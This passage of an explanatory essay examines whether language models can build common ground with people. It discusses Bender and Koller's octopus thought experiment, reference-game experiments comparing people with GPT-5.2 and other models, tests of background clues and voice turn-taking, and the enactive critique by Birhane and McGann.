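that pairs expressions *e* in *E* with the communicative intents *i* in *I* that people can use them to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A listener starts from what the words conventionally mean and uses knowledge of the speaker and the situation to infer the intent. Tom's "My knee is bad today" conventionally means that his knee is in poor shape, while his intent is to avoid walking up a hill. Since intents concern things outside language, Bender and Koller hold that no amount of text is enough to learn the relation.

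In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus gets through small talk, but when A describes a catapult for coconuts, it can only repeat praise B has used before. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

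B can't see the bear either, but could help A because B knows what bears and sticks are like. So the thought experiment concerns what a system has learned, not what it perceives during the conversation.

Bender and Koller also cite research in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from an adult attending to the same object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but a system with vastly more text might learn differently.

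Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, so by their own account their argument doesn't cover most current chatbots. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs or signs of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that those data reflect what people intend. Developers now train many chatbots on images and on people's ratings of their replies. A current chatbot's sensible advice about bears therefore doesn't refute the claim about text alone.

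One can also object that text carries more information about the world than Bender and Koller allow. They argue that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But the transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves learned to represent a board it had never seen, which lets it respond to games that weren't in its training data. Bender and Koller could answer that Othello moves completely determine the board, whereas messages about coconuts don't determine what a coconut is. Philosophers who think much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words would still say the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means. Bender and Koller grant that models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

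### Describing what both can see

If missing senses were the main problem, models that can see should build common ground much as people do. Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing one or both partners in the basket task with GPT-5.2. A "director" saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them so that a "matcher", who had the same 12 and four others, could put them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in new orders. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning setting to keep its replies quick, but instructed it to write brief reasoning before each message. They also gave it the full message history.

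| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change in accuracy per round | Average change in words describing the baskets per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4 points | −37 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5 points | −2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15 points | −37 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Below 80% | −1 point | −32 |

GPT-5.2 could evidently tell the baskets apart, since two copies of it did better than people in the first round. But only the human pairs became both more accurate and briefer. By the third round, one pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". When GPT-5.2 directed a person, its descriptions became shorter after the first round but were harder to recognize because it kept introducing new words. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so not all of the errors came from poor descriptions.

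With reasoning turned on, pairs of GPT-5.2 models got between 83% and 100% right in every round. Accuracy had little room to rise, since the pairs started at 92% or 100% and a single error among 12 baskets lowers accuracy by 8 points. Zeng and colleagues also ran each setting at most twice. They saw no sign of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily. The models' descriptions are better evidence for that conclusion, because the models stayed wordy and kept repeating themselves.

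*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in PhotoBook, a game in which each player has three pictures and must work out which ones the other player also has. The researchers had three older models play 50 games each with copies of themselves and compared them with human pairs over three rounds.

| Players | Average score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
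|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People averaged about five words per turn and GPT-4.1 more than fifty. A person who offers a few words at a time can stop as soon as the partner recognizes the picture, saving both of them effort. People also stopped introducing new words sooner than any of the models. GPT-4.1's score was partly luck, because it often copied its partner's answers, which worked whenever both players happened to have the same correct answers. Prompting the models for more concise, humanlike conversation made them more efficient.

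Models can converge on names under some conditions. Zeng and colleagues describe two relevant studies. In the first, by Jones and colleagues, pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds of abstract figures, as did pairs of people. Pairs of one person and one model did poorly, even when the prompt asked the model for shorter, more humanlike descriptions. In the second, Hua and colleagues found that models didn't develop short expressions on their own in text-only games, but that training shortened their messages by up to 26%. Since the same weakness appears with and without pictures, missing senses can't be its main cause.

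### Clues in the background

People also learn things from a situation that nobody mentions. A visitor who hears meowing from the next room learns that the host has a cat. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up such clues from photos and voice messages. Its 20 fictional users had an average of 32 conversations each. They stated some facts outright or showed them in the foreground of a picture. Other facts appeared only at the edge of pictures or as background sounds, though each came up several times.

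The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions with four options. These are the percentages of correct answers about facts that appeared only in the background:

| What people or models had to work from | People | Qwen3-Omni | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, which the models searched | 54 | 51 | 46 |
| Only the relevant pictures and sounds | 88 | 66 | 44 |
| Only written descriptions of the relevant clues | 87 | 82 | 78 |

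With the whole history, people hardly did better than Qwen3-Omni and missed many of the same clues. When they received only the relevant pictures and sounds, they did much better than either model. The models did well when someone had already put the clues into words, so their main weakness in that comparison was interpreting pictures and sounds.

Models also had difficulties beyond interpreting pictures. In another test, people read a written version of the whole history, with captions for the pictures and sounds, and answered 83% of the background questions correctly. Two text models, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, answered at most 42% correctly with the same kind of captions, whichever memory system they used. The captions must have contained most of the clues, since people could find them. More detailed captions helped the models but made their inputs much longer.

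An assistant can notice a clue without the clue becoming common ground. If it hears meowing in a user's voice message and recommends cat food, the user may wonder how it knew about the cat.

### Speaking and listening at once

People in the same room also use timing. A listener says "uh huh" while the speaker is still talking, and both can usually tell a pause for thought from the end of a turn. Most voice systems have handled this with a fixed rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), earlier voice modes in ChatGPT used silence to detect the end of a turn, so a brief pause could cause the model to interrupt.

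Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, measured how often voice systems speak at pauses where a human listener kept quiet. They played the systems recordings of casual human conversations up to one of these pauses and recorded what the systems did. GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice stayed silent at no more than 2% of the pauses, and often started so late that the speaker had already resumed. Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time, stayed silent at 39% and 22%. The researchers chose pauses where it was tempting to speak, from lively conversations, so these systems probably interrupt less often in ordinary use.

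When the researchers changed the silence-detection rule so that GPT Realtime waited for 500 milliseconds of silence instead of 300, it spoke during 17% of the pauses instead of 26%. *Instruct-FD* (2026) left GPT Realtime out of a test of turn-taking because the model's interface requires the user to signal an interruption instead of letting the model manage the exchange. Errors like speaking during a pause are better evidence about the program around a model than about what the model can learn from hearing someone speak.

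Waiting longer also has a drawback. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested how systems carry out spoken requests that contain hesitations and self-corrections. GPT Realtime interrupted least, at 13.5%, and Ultravox most, at 48%. Gemini Live 3.1 responded fastest but didn't respond at all in 22% of cases.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, processes incoming speech while it talks and decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that this benchmark tests whether a system stays quiet when the user merely pauses and takes its turn when the user finishes or interrupts. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found almost 80% fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based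 systems. These figures come from OpenAI and a customer, but they are consistent with Bastani and Modarressi's finding that models are better at staying silent when no outside rule forces them to reply.

GPT-Live can also say "mhmm" while the user is talking. Like a written "I understand", this doesn't show that it has followed what the user said.

### Sharing attention through a camera

At launch, GPT-Live couldn't use video or screen sharing. Thurrott (2026) reported that these features remained available in the older, turn-based voice mode. ChatGPT users therefore had to choose between a model that could listen while it spoke and one that could see video or a shared screen.

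A system that combined the two, with access to the user's location and a clock, would have enough information to interpret "here", "now" and "downstairs" in most conversations. It would still lack part of what Tom and the baker share. Suppose Tom points his phone at a shelf of cakes and says "that one". The model has to work out which cake he means, and he can't see which one it has picked. The baker would touch a cake and raise an eyebrow to check. An app could similarly outline the cake on the screen and let Tom correct it.

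The power cut in the hallway is harder. If the lights go out while Tom's camera is on, the picture goes dark, but it would also go dark if he put the phone in his pocket. Even if the model correctly infers the power cut, it isn't common ground until Tom has some sign that the model has inferred it. A person beside him would gasp or say something. The model could make it common ground in one turn by asking, "Did the lights just go out?"

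Shared attention thus seems to require signals in both directions, which engineers can add, and a model trained to use them well. The basket experiments suggest that training is the larger obstacle. GPT-5.2 had the pictures and the full message history, and human matchers told it when they had understood, but it still didn't settle on names for the baskets with them. A fair test of live video would compare a model with a person on a video call, who also sees only what the camera shows.

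### Bodies and stakes

Some critics think better sensors would not address the main problem. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture from data. They take an enactive view, on which language is something living beings do together, and argue that language models lack three of its features: embodiment; participation, which means taking part in an interaction that the partners shape jointly; and precariousness, which means that the interaction can go wrong and the people in it have something to lose.

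Birhane and McGann argue that even written exchanges between people remain rooted in bodily life, so on their view, phone calls and letters don't show that language can do without a body. Mara's sister may be miles away, but she knows what it is like to be tired at the end of the day, and a careless message can hurt her.

The commentator Stephen Downes, in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, calls their article "really wrong", though in interesting ways. He notes that it opposes a computational theory of mind and treats embodiment, participation and precariousness as non-computational. Someone who thinks minds work by processing information can accept that people have all three and still deny that understanding language requires them.

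The enactive argument is most convincing as a claim about process. A chatbot that sends Tom up the wrong hill doesn't have to climb it, so it doesn't check the address to spare itself the climb. The argument's predictions about performance are less clear. People may be quick to repair misunderstandings because they suffer the consequences, but developers can train a model to ask before it answers, and such training has worked in short text conversations. If having something at stake matters for performance, even trained models should fail where having something to lose helps people succeed. The basket experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, since the people in it were working for pay and GPT-5.2 hadn't been trained for the task.

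Birhane and McGann allow that someone may one day build an artificial system that uses language in their full sense. By their criteria, such a system would have to be vulnerable to harm, and connecting a camera to a chatbot doesn't make it vulnerable.
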